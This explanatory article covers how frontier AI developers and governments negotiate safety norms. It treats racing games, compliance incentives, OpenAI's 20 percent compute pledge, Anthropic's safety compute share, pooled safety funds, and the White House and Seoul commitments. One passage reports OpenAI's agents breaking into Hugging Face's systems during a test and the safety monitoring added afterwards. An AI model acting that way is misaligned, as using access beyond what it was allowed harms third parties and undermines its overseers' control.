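# How AI developers and governments negotiate shared norms on safety spending, compute and testing

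## Why safety norms among AI developers have to be negotiated

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Since 2023 these companies have bargained with governments, outside testers and one another over how much each should do to keep its models safe, and how others could check that it had done so. Some of the result is now law, but much of it consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires and that specify no penalty for breach.

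AI developers have to negotiate safety norms because how much each one loses by being cautious depends on what its rivals do. A company that spends six months on extra safety work may lose customers, investors and researchers if its rivals don't do the same, but loses little if they do. Each company's willingness to make promises therefore depends on what it expects from the others.

### What the parties bargain over

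Three demands recur in proposals for shared safety norms. Some proposals would require a company to devote a "safety share" to safety work, meaning a fraction of a stated total such as all of its computing power or its research budget. Others would limit the computing power used to train a single model or to do all the work that makes models more capable. Still others would require companies to test models for dangerous abilities and let outsiders do some of the testing.

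Compute, or computing power, refers to the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses. Engineers measure it in chip-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training uses compute to produce a model from large amounts of data, and inference uses it to run the finished model, for customers or inside the company. Anyone who holds data, algorithms or a finished model can copy them, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this makes compute an unusually good point of control. A large cluster is hard to hide, its owner can shut users out, its output is easy to measure, and a small number of firms dominate key steps in making the chips.

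A developer uses compute to serve customers (inference), to make models more capable (capabilities research, including training) and to make them less likely to cause harm (safety research). In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes a reference case in which a developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capabilities research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Gan also cites one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so a larger share for safety has to come out of serving customers, which reduces revenue, or out of capabilities research, which slows development.

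Safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one, but cannot so easily see what the training is for. The same project can also serve both purposes. When a developer trains a model further on people's ratings of its answers, the model becomes less likely to give dangerous advice, and more people will pay for it. A developer required to devote a share of its resources to safety could count such a project towards that share without changing anything it does.

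Compute limits and testing requirements also have weaknesses. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, compares a compute limit to a cap on a car's fuel, which works only until engineers build a more efficient engine. Requiring a model to pass a test before its developer may go further causes hardly any delay if the model is safe. But the requirement is only as good as the test, and it takes effect when the model already exists and could be stolen.

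### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced, and each can either keep to an agreed standard of caution or race. The table shows invented payoffs in billions of dollars, adjusted for the chance of a disaster, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If developer B is cautious, developer A earns 6 by being cautious too and 8 by racing, because it launches first and takes B's customers. If B races, A earns nothing by being cautious and 3 by racing. A therefore earns more by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is one kind of collective-action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain if all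 cooperated but each expects to do better by defecting.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this reasoning to AI companies while all three worked at OpenAI. Cooperation, as they define it, leaves companies free to compete on everything except the level of care. They name five factors that make it more likely. Four change the payoffs in the table: a larger reward for joint caution (the 6), a smaller loss for a company that is cautious alone (the 0), a smaller gain from racing against a cautious rival (the 8), and a worse outcome when everybody races (the 3). The fifth is trust, meaning how likely each company thinks the other is to cooperate. With the table's current payoffs, trust makes no difference, because a company does better by racing even if its rival is certain to be cautious.

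At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what such an agreement would take.

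### When compliance pays

Suppose A and B sign an agreement to be cautious, and B keeps it. A earns 6 by complying. If A cheats it earns 8, but with probability *p* somebody detects the breach and A pays a penalty *F*, so its expected payoff is 8 − *pF*. Compliance pays when 6 ≥ 8 − *pF*, that is, when *pF* ≥ 2. In general:

probability of detection × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

If auditors catch one cheat in four, the penalty must be at least 8 billion dollars, four times the 2 billion dollar gain, to deter cheating. Deterrence requires both a chance of detection and a penalty for those caught.

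The penalty can also be a return to racing. If B responds to a detected breach by racing again, A falls from 8 to 3, and this loss of 5 makes a detection probability of 2/5, or 40 percent, enough to deter cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same logic to two countries that agree to pause, with payoffs of 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival fails to answer and 1.0 for an open race. Detection then has to succeed about 32 percent of the time, and early enough for the rival to respond. These payoffs are illustrative, and at that detection rate a country that did cheat would still get away with it 68 percent of the time. Gan also shows that no party will pay more for monitoring than it gains from having the agreement, which in the company table is 6 − 3, or 3 billion dollars.

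### Repetition, more rivals and doubt

Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so the threat of retaliation can partly replace a penalty. If A cheats in one round, it gains 2, but B then races in every later round, which costs A 3 each time. If A values a dollar in the next round at *d* dollars today, cheating doesn't pay when 2 ≤ 3*d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 0.4. If B needs two rounds to notice, A gains twice before it loses anything, and *d* must be at least 0.63. Secrecy therefore weakens restraint even between patient companies. Speed also weakens it because, as Askell and colleagues point out, very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game with a single round.

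*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that doesn't depend on their choices. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back without government intervention when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time before releasing them. The firms in the model know how large the risk is, but nobody in the industry does.

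In most models, adding companies increases the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would ruin every developer, but each one considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to move. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates this effect for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, two racing labs cross this period in about 28 months with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, three labs in 18 months with a 75 percent chance, and four in under 15 months with an 81 percent chance. A common rule binding all three labs in the three-lab case would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan took the 18 months and the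 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the effect deserves more weight than its size.

An agreement that passes the compliance test can still fail if the companies doubt each other. In the company table, a penalty of 10 with a 25 percent chance of detection makes the expected penalty for racing 2.5. Against a cautious rival, racing then earns 5.5 and caution earns 6. Against a racing rival, racing earns 0.5 and caution earns zero. A will therefore comply only if it thinks B is at least 50 percent likely to comply. At the same detection rate, the penalty must exceed 12 for caution to be the better choice whatever B does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop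 immediately or race to the end. In their model, better monitoring can at first do harm, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

Dislike between companies matters as well as doubt. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which "enmity" ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, a company regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, so it has little reason to give up speed for safety.

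There is little evidence on how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe development and an unsafe kind that was faster and better paid but raised their own chance of a setback. Their choices did not differ significantly between a maximum risk of 60 percent and one of 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted, before collecting data, that a higher maximum would make people more careful. Participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, people tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. That fits the theory, but the risk in the experiment fell on the individual player, whereas the catastrophe in the models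 falls on everyone.

### Whether the developers are in this game at all

The table assumes a payoff of 8 for racing past a cautious rival, but several writers doubt that this prize exists, because a laggard may be able to copy the leader. Askell and colleagues concede that a company entering a market late can use the leader's research for free, learn from its customers and wait for clearer rules, and that in other industries these advantages may often outweigh those of arriving first. A leader that pauses also loses less ground to a rival that copies, since the rival runs short of discoveries to use. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind and draws 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan also shows that if every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace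 a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and only in part, which weakens the argument.

Safer products may also sell better. Buyers who can judge a product's safety pay more for a safer one, and a company that releases a dangerous one loses its reputation. Askell and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that buyers of AI can judge its safety, since even experts struggle to explain what a large model does. Drug companies, like AI developers, want to reach the market quickly, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure already make safety failures expensive for drug companies.

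A more radical objection is that racing is a bad bet even for a selfish player. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly in the racer's own interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most tasks.) *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, also disputes the standard picture, and an essay in Fortune (2026) compares competition between countries to a "stag hunt", in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. Replacing each 8 in the company table with a 5 turns it into a stag hunt. Neither company then gains by betraying a cautious rival, so each needs only assurance that the other will be cautious.

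Companies' conduct does not show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A company would reserve that right in either game, because being the only cautious developer is the worst outcome in both. Telling the games apart would require seeing whether a developer still held back after verifying that all the others were doing so. Under either game, an agreement needs a way for each side to see what the other is doing. The main difference for someone drafting it is that a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty, while a stag hunt may not.

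### The parties and their interests

Developers do not all want the same terms. A leader can accept rules that preserve the current ranking, but a company close behind has more to lose from them. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Competition law also restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.

Chip makers and cloud companies could lose revenue under a compute limit, because it would restrict what they sell. They also hold much of the evidence needed to check whether developers comply. Sastry and colleagues propose that cloud providers report large training runs and that governments keep an international register of AI chips.

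Governments want to be protected from catastrophe and to keep their own industry ahead, but these aims conflict whenever a rule binds only domestic firms. Governments also usually know less about a model than its developer does. Askell and colleagues observe that a regulator that cannot assess a risk may be too strict or too lax, and that companies can move to a country with looser rules.

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, want early and deep access. Where no law grants it, they depend on the goodwill of the company they are judging. Employees can see things that outsiders cannot, and some have pressed their employers over the social effects of their products. Civil society groups and academics can embarrass a developer that breaks a promise. In 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the United States government to support an international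 effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI development. Investors want growth, which favours speed, but they also want reliable financial accounts, which can reveal how a developer uses its compute.

### The forms an agreement can take

The forms differ in the two quantities of the compliance condition: who can detect a breach and what a breach costs.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who can detect a breach | What a breach costs |
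|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | One company | Staff, journalists | Reputation |
| Reciprocal pledge | Each company, while the others comply | Rivals | The others' compliance |
| Signed code | All signatories | Whoever the text names, if anyone | Embarrassment, expulsion or a regulator's attention |
| Contract | The parties to it | The other party | Damages, or loss of access or supply |
| Statute | Every company it covers | A regulator, a court | Fines, orders to stop |
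| Treaty | States, which must then bind their companies | Inspectors, other states | Sanctions, or the other states' withdrawal |

Companies can issue a pledge in an afternoon, but a treaty can take years. Agreements that are easier to make tend to lack a penalty, a monitor or both. For example, the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for audits but sets no penalties. Some arrangements combine different forms of agreement, as when a regulator accepts compliance with an industry code as evidence that a company obeys a statute.

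Older industries offer some evidence that self-regulation works better with government backing. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes. Chemical companies run Responsible Care, while the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among their operators. Scholars generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is that, unlike Responsible Care, it had an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions.

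## Pledges to spend a fixed share of compute or money on safety

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI made a unilateral pledge to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research. Less than a year later it had disbanded the team at the centre of the announcement, and people close to that team were disputing whether the company had kept its pledge.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

The promise came in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems follow human intent. The Superalignment team was to work out how to do this for superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. OpenAI hoped to solve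 the problem within four years.

In July 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. The pledge doesn't cover compute secured after that date, and it sets a deadline of July 2027 but no schedule. OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem rather than to its new team, which it called its "chief basic research bet" while expecting many other teams to contribute. However, the summary at the top of the announcement gives the impression that the compute was for the new team, because it introduces the team and promises the compute to "this effort" in the same sentence.

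Some early readers missed these limits. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute power "it has secured over the next four years". Leaving out "to date" makes it sound as if the amount pledged would grow with the company.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor the company responded to Kahn. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised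 a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

The team also lost its main advocate. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after this, while another said it had been a problem from the beginning. The sources also said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about the team's share. In May 2024 Sutskever formally left and Leike resigned, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded that OpenAI would put much more weight on testing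 models in development than on theoretical work about future ones.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise covered and when it was due. In a letter to United States senators later in 2024, the company wrote that the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. The 2023 announcement only partly supports this. It mentions other teams, but it reserves the compute for superintelligence alignment and describes work on the safety of current products, such as preventing misuse and reducing bias, as additional. The letter's category, "AI safety", is broad enough to include that additional work, much of which OpenAI would have done anyway. Because the deadline is July 2027, the company could still claim in December 2026 that it has time to deliver. The best-supported criticism is the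 narrower one that OpenAI promised a large amount of compute when it launched the team, turned down the team's requests for much less, and never told it when the rest would come.

Outsiders could not settle the matter without knowing how much compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023, what unit it used to measure the 20 percent, and what each later job on its chips was for. The announcement contains none of this and names no auditor or reporting date. The public relied on information from staff, who had reason to keep quiet because departing employees had to sign agreements that allowed OpenAI to take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Kahn's sources still spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing equity. Under the compliance condition, the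 chance of detection therefore depended on people who could lose a great deal by speaking, and the only penalty was embarrassment.

Executives at OpenAI still decide who gets compute. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), researchers apply to them for computing "credits", and people close to the company said that those not working on language models often received too little or none. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied that OpenAI had turned away from long-term research, which he said still took up most of its compute and investment. His statement covers safety and capabilities research together, so it doesn't show how much goes to safety.

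### What the percentage is a share of

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how the 20 percent was to be calculated. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

These differences become large when a company grows. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, uses 60 for research and 40 to serve customers, and promises 20 percent to safety. It later grows to 300 units and still puts 60 percent, or 180 units, into research.

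| What the company promised | Safety compute at 100 units | Safety compute at 300 units | Share of all compute at 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute | 20 | 60 | 20% |
| 20% of research compute | 12 | 36 | 12% |
| 20% of the original stock, every year | 20 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 20% of the original stock, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 1.7% |

Once the company has grown, the most generous reading of the pledge gives safety researchers twelve times as much compute as the least generous. OpenAI's wording fits the last two rows of the table. Its compute has also grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share of a smaller total a year earlier. A promise based on OpenAI's July 2023 stock of compute therefore commits a smaller fraction of its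 compute every year.

Each denominator also has a different drawback. If the promise refers to research compute, the company can reduce its commitment by reclassifying some research as product development. For example, relabelling 20 of its 60 research units would cut the amount set aside for safety from 12 units to 8, even though its chips would be doing the same work. If the promise refers to all compute, relabelling makes no difference, but a surge in customer demand increases the commitment whether or not the company's models have become more dangerous. A promise based on the original stock avoids both problems and is the easiest to budget for, but it becomes a smaller share of the company's compute as the company adds more.

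Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating how much compute each of five developers uses for research and for inference, including chips that it rents from other companies. The amount used for safety is harder to estimate, because only the developer knows which jobs were safety work. Some proposals for minimum shares therefore rely on disclosures checked by an auditor.

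### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, wrote it with about two dozen colleagues and had circulated the proposal in October 2023.

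The paper argued that spending on safety should be comparable to spending on capabilities. Companies were spending vast sums on making AI more capable, while by one estimate only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. Researchers did not yet know how to oversee systems that know more than their overseers, make models behave reliably in new situations, understand what happens inside them, or test for dangerous abilities. More capable models would not solve these problems by themselves, and research takes time, so the work had to start before the dangerous systems existed. A company under competitive pressure would not do enough of this work, because it gains the profits from its products but bears only part of the harm.

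A third of research can come to the same amount as OpenAI's fifth of compute because the two use different denominators. In the example company, a third of the 60 research units is 20 units, the same as 20 percent of all compute. The requirements differ more if the company grows to 300 units of total compute and research keeps the same share. The one-third rule then requires 60 units for safety, while a promise based on the original stock still requires at most 20.

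The proposal's target of one third applies to a company's budget, which includes salaries as well as compute, so a company could meet it by hiring people and giving them few chips. The target also counts spending on "ethical use", which covers much more than the technical problems that motivate the proposal. The figure of a third expresses a priority and isn't based on an estimate of how much research the problems need. Public funders could adopt the target more easily than companies, because a research council that moves a third of its AI grants to safety doesn't lose customers to a rival. A company acting alone might, which is the problem in the two-company game.

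### What developers now disclose

Anthropic has published the most specific figure for the share of compute used for safety. About 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters). For research carried out by AI itself, the figure was about 12 percent. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) dates the sample to 13 to 20 July and lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation as examples of safety work.

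Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If Anthropic divided its compute like the example company, that would be 3.6 percent of its total compute. In Gan's reference case, safety gets 5 percent of all compute, or about 9 percent of research compute, which is about 1.5 times Anthropic's estimate.

To be cautious, Anthropic classed compute as capabilities work when a project served safety and capabilities equally, which lowers the safety share. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) also recommends erring towards the capabilities label, because a company that wanted to look safe would count doubtful projects as safety work. Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research depends more on skilled people than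 on chips. For example, a team of fifty reading transcripts of a model's behaviour may use less compute in a month than one training run uses in an hour.

A single week is a short sample. If the example company spends 3.6 units on safety out of 60 for research, its share is 6 percent. If a 20-unit training run finishes before the week begins, the same 3.6 units are 9 percent of the remaining 40. Anthropic is also the only source for its figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so that they can monitor measures of this kind.

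Anthropic argues that compute is worth reporting because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This argument supports publishing total compute more strongly than it supports publishing the share used for safety.

Press reports on the figure have differed on what it measures. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, published by Bloomberg, reported that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring", but the figure was a share of research compute and covered safety research rather than monitoring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported the 6 percent correctly but presented the 12 percent as the share of research compute used by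 AI-driven research. Journalists arrived at three different quantities from a single blog post, so a treaty or statute that specified only "12 percent for safety" would invite the same confusion among people with money at stake.

Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute from training to safety. This is the size of a transfer, so calculating safety's resulting share also requires knowing how much compute it received before. The percentage could also refer to either all compute or only training compute. If a company uses 40 of its 100 units of compute for training, the transfer would be 5 to 10 units in the first case and 2 to 4 in the second.

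In August 2026 OpenAI gave a second figure. It had introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work after its agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it. The figure matches the 2023 pledge only by coincidence. If a company had 100 units of compute and used 60 for research, monitoring 10 of those 60 would take 2 units, or 2 percent of the company's compute, and monitoring all 60 would take 12. The total compute used for monitoring therefore depends on how much work OpenAI considers risky.

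Monitoring catches bad behaviour in a company's current systems, and the company needs it to operate them. The Superalignment team was supposed to research how to align future systems, and such research may produce nothing useful for years. A developer that could count both towards one safety share would have a strong reason to fill it with monitoring.

### Whether customers or researchers give up the compute

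Pledges rarely specify whether the compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. Gan models a regulator that wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe but limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. Taking compute from customers makes their service slower or scarcer now, without delaying new capabilities. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but the world spends longer at each level of risk and customers wait longer for better models. When customers stand to gain a lot from the finished technology, they lose less if the compute comes from their current service. When they stand to gain less, it makes sense to take some from capabilities research as well.

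In the model's baseline, a developer that takes its safety compute from customers and spends it early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the initial risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. The starting probabilities and the rate at which compute produces safety knowledge are assumptions. The assumed rate matters a great deal if Anthropic is right that people are often scarcer than compute.

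Gan finds that safety research helps most when it comes early, because knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger at every later stage. But the wording of OpenAI's pledge allowed most of the compute to arrive in the fourth year. Gan also finds that a developer loses little by committing to a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. This counts against the common objection that a company should stay flexible until it has learned more. However, this second finding doesn't hold if safety work also makes models more capable, as training on people's ratings does. A larger safety share can then speed up the danger it was meant to reduce.

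### Pooled funds

Developers have also given money to common funds that pay outside researchers. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded that July. The four companies and several philanthropic donors, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, committed a little over 10 million dollars. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, first administered the grants with advice from outside experts and company staff, and the Forum later took over. The Forum's *Publications* show a first round of grants in April 2024 and a new group of recipients in December 2025.

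The British government's AI Security Institute leads a second pool, the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with about 15 million pounds. Its backers include the Canadian government's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which contributes computing credits. In February 2026 OpenAI added 5.6 million pounds and Microsoft joined, bringing the total to about 27 million pounds, or roughly 36 million dollars. The institute selects projects with help from an expert advisory board that includes Bengio. Individual grants can reach 1 million pounds.

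Who awards the money matters because outside researchers may find things that embarrass the donors. A government body awards the Alignment Project's grants, while an association whose members are the companies manages the AI Safety Fund. Both funds still have an advantage over an internal compute pledge, because a university can confirm that it received a grant, and an executive at the donor company can't then reverse the decision.

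The two funds together come to about 46 million dollars, which is tiny by the industry's standards. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The two funds would cover less than half of one percent of a single 10-billion-dollar project. Infrastructure is not the same as research spending, and a modest grant can support a mathematician or a small university group for years. But it can't pay for the experiments the Superalignment team had wanted its compute for, which were on the scale at which developers train their models.

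## The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024

OpenAI made its compute pledge alone. In the same month, it joined six other companies in making safety promises to the United States government, and in May 2024 it was one of 16 companies that made stricter promises at an international summit in Seoul. Both sets of promises are voluntary. They describe what a company should do in much more detail than the compute pledge does, but nobody is responsible for checking that companies do it.

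### Eight promises to the White House

President Biden's administration brokered the 2023 commitments. In May 2023 the president and vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House later held a meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. On 21 July the White House announced that these four companies and Amazon, Inflection and Meta had made eight commitments. Its fact sheet, reproduced in the AI policy archive AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists 20 governments that the administration had consulted. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

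The table lists the promises. Its last column shows how many yes-or-no questions Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later asked about each one in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

| Subject | What the companies promised | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking | 3 |
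| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks and attempts to get around safeguards | 4 |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders | 3 |
| Reports of flaws | Reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities | 2 |
| Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or other signs that AI made a sound or image | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | 7 |
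| Research on social risks | Study harms such as bias, protect privacy and children, and support safety teams | 4 |
| Social benefits | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer, and teach people about AI | 3 |

The White House commitments are three pages long, and much of the text is vague. Companies promised to advance privacy, for example, without a definition of what that would involve. The text also set no date for reporting back. On the day of the announcement, PBS pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

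The July version covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could have signed without its next model being covered. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one, which made the commitments meaningful for companies like Salesforce and Adobe. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the commitments stayed in place.

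### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 questions from the commitments themselves. For each of the 16 signatories, they searched for documents the company had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a point if the documents showed that it had taken the action in the question. They did not use leaks or press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363, or 76 percent. The whole team discussed the combinations on which the two had disagreed.

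| Signed in | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13% |

The average score across all companies was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. These are the four companies whose chief executives went to the White House in May 2023. Companies in the first two rounds had all had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored well because the promises already matched how they worked. If so, the scores don't show that signing changed what the companies did. Apple had only five months, which may explain part of its low score.

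Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 percent, and half the companies scored zero. This result is harder to excuse than the one for model weights, because companies have to publicise a reward for it to attract reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them.

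Marking AI content had the highest average, 92 percent, but that figure is misleading. The promise didn't apply to eight companies, which made no models that produce sound or images, yet they received all four points. Those points are 13 percent of the total, as much as Apple's entire score. The overall percentages also depend heavily on disclosure. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 questions and the security of model weights for three, so a company with no evidence of protecting its weights could still score 90 percent.

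A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their weights. Some of the points awarded are equally uncertain. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would satisfy them and require a public report after a set period, such as six months.

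### What the companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later. The UK government last added names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit, in Paris.

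The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats all eight White House promises as "current best practices". It then adds obligations that apply specifically to severe risks:

- A company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it did something to reduce the risk, and explains how it chose them.
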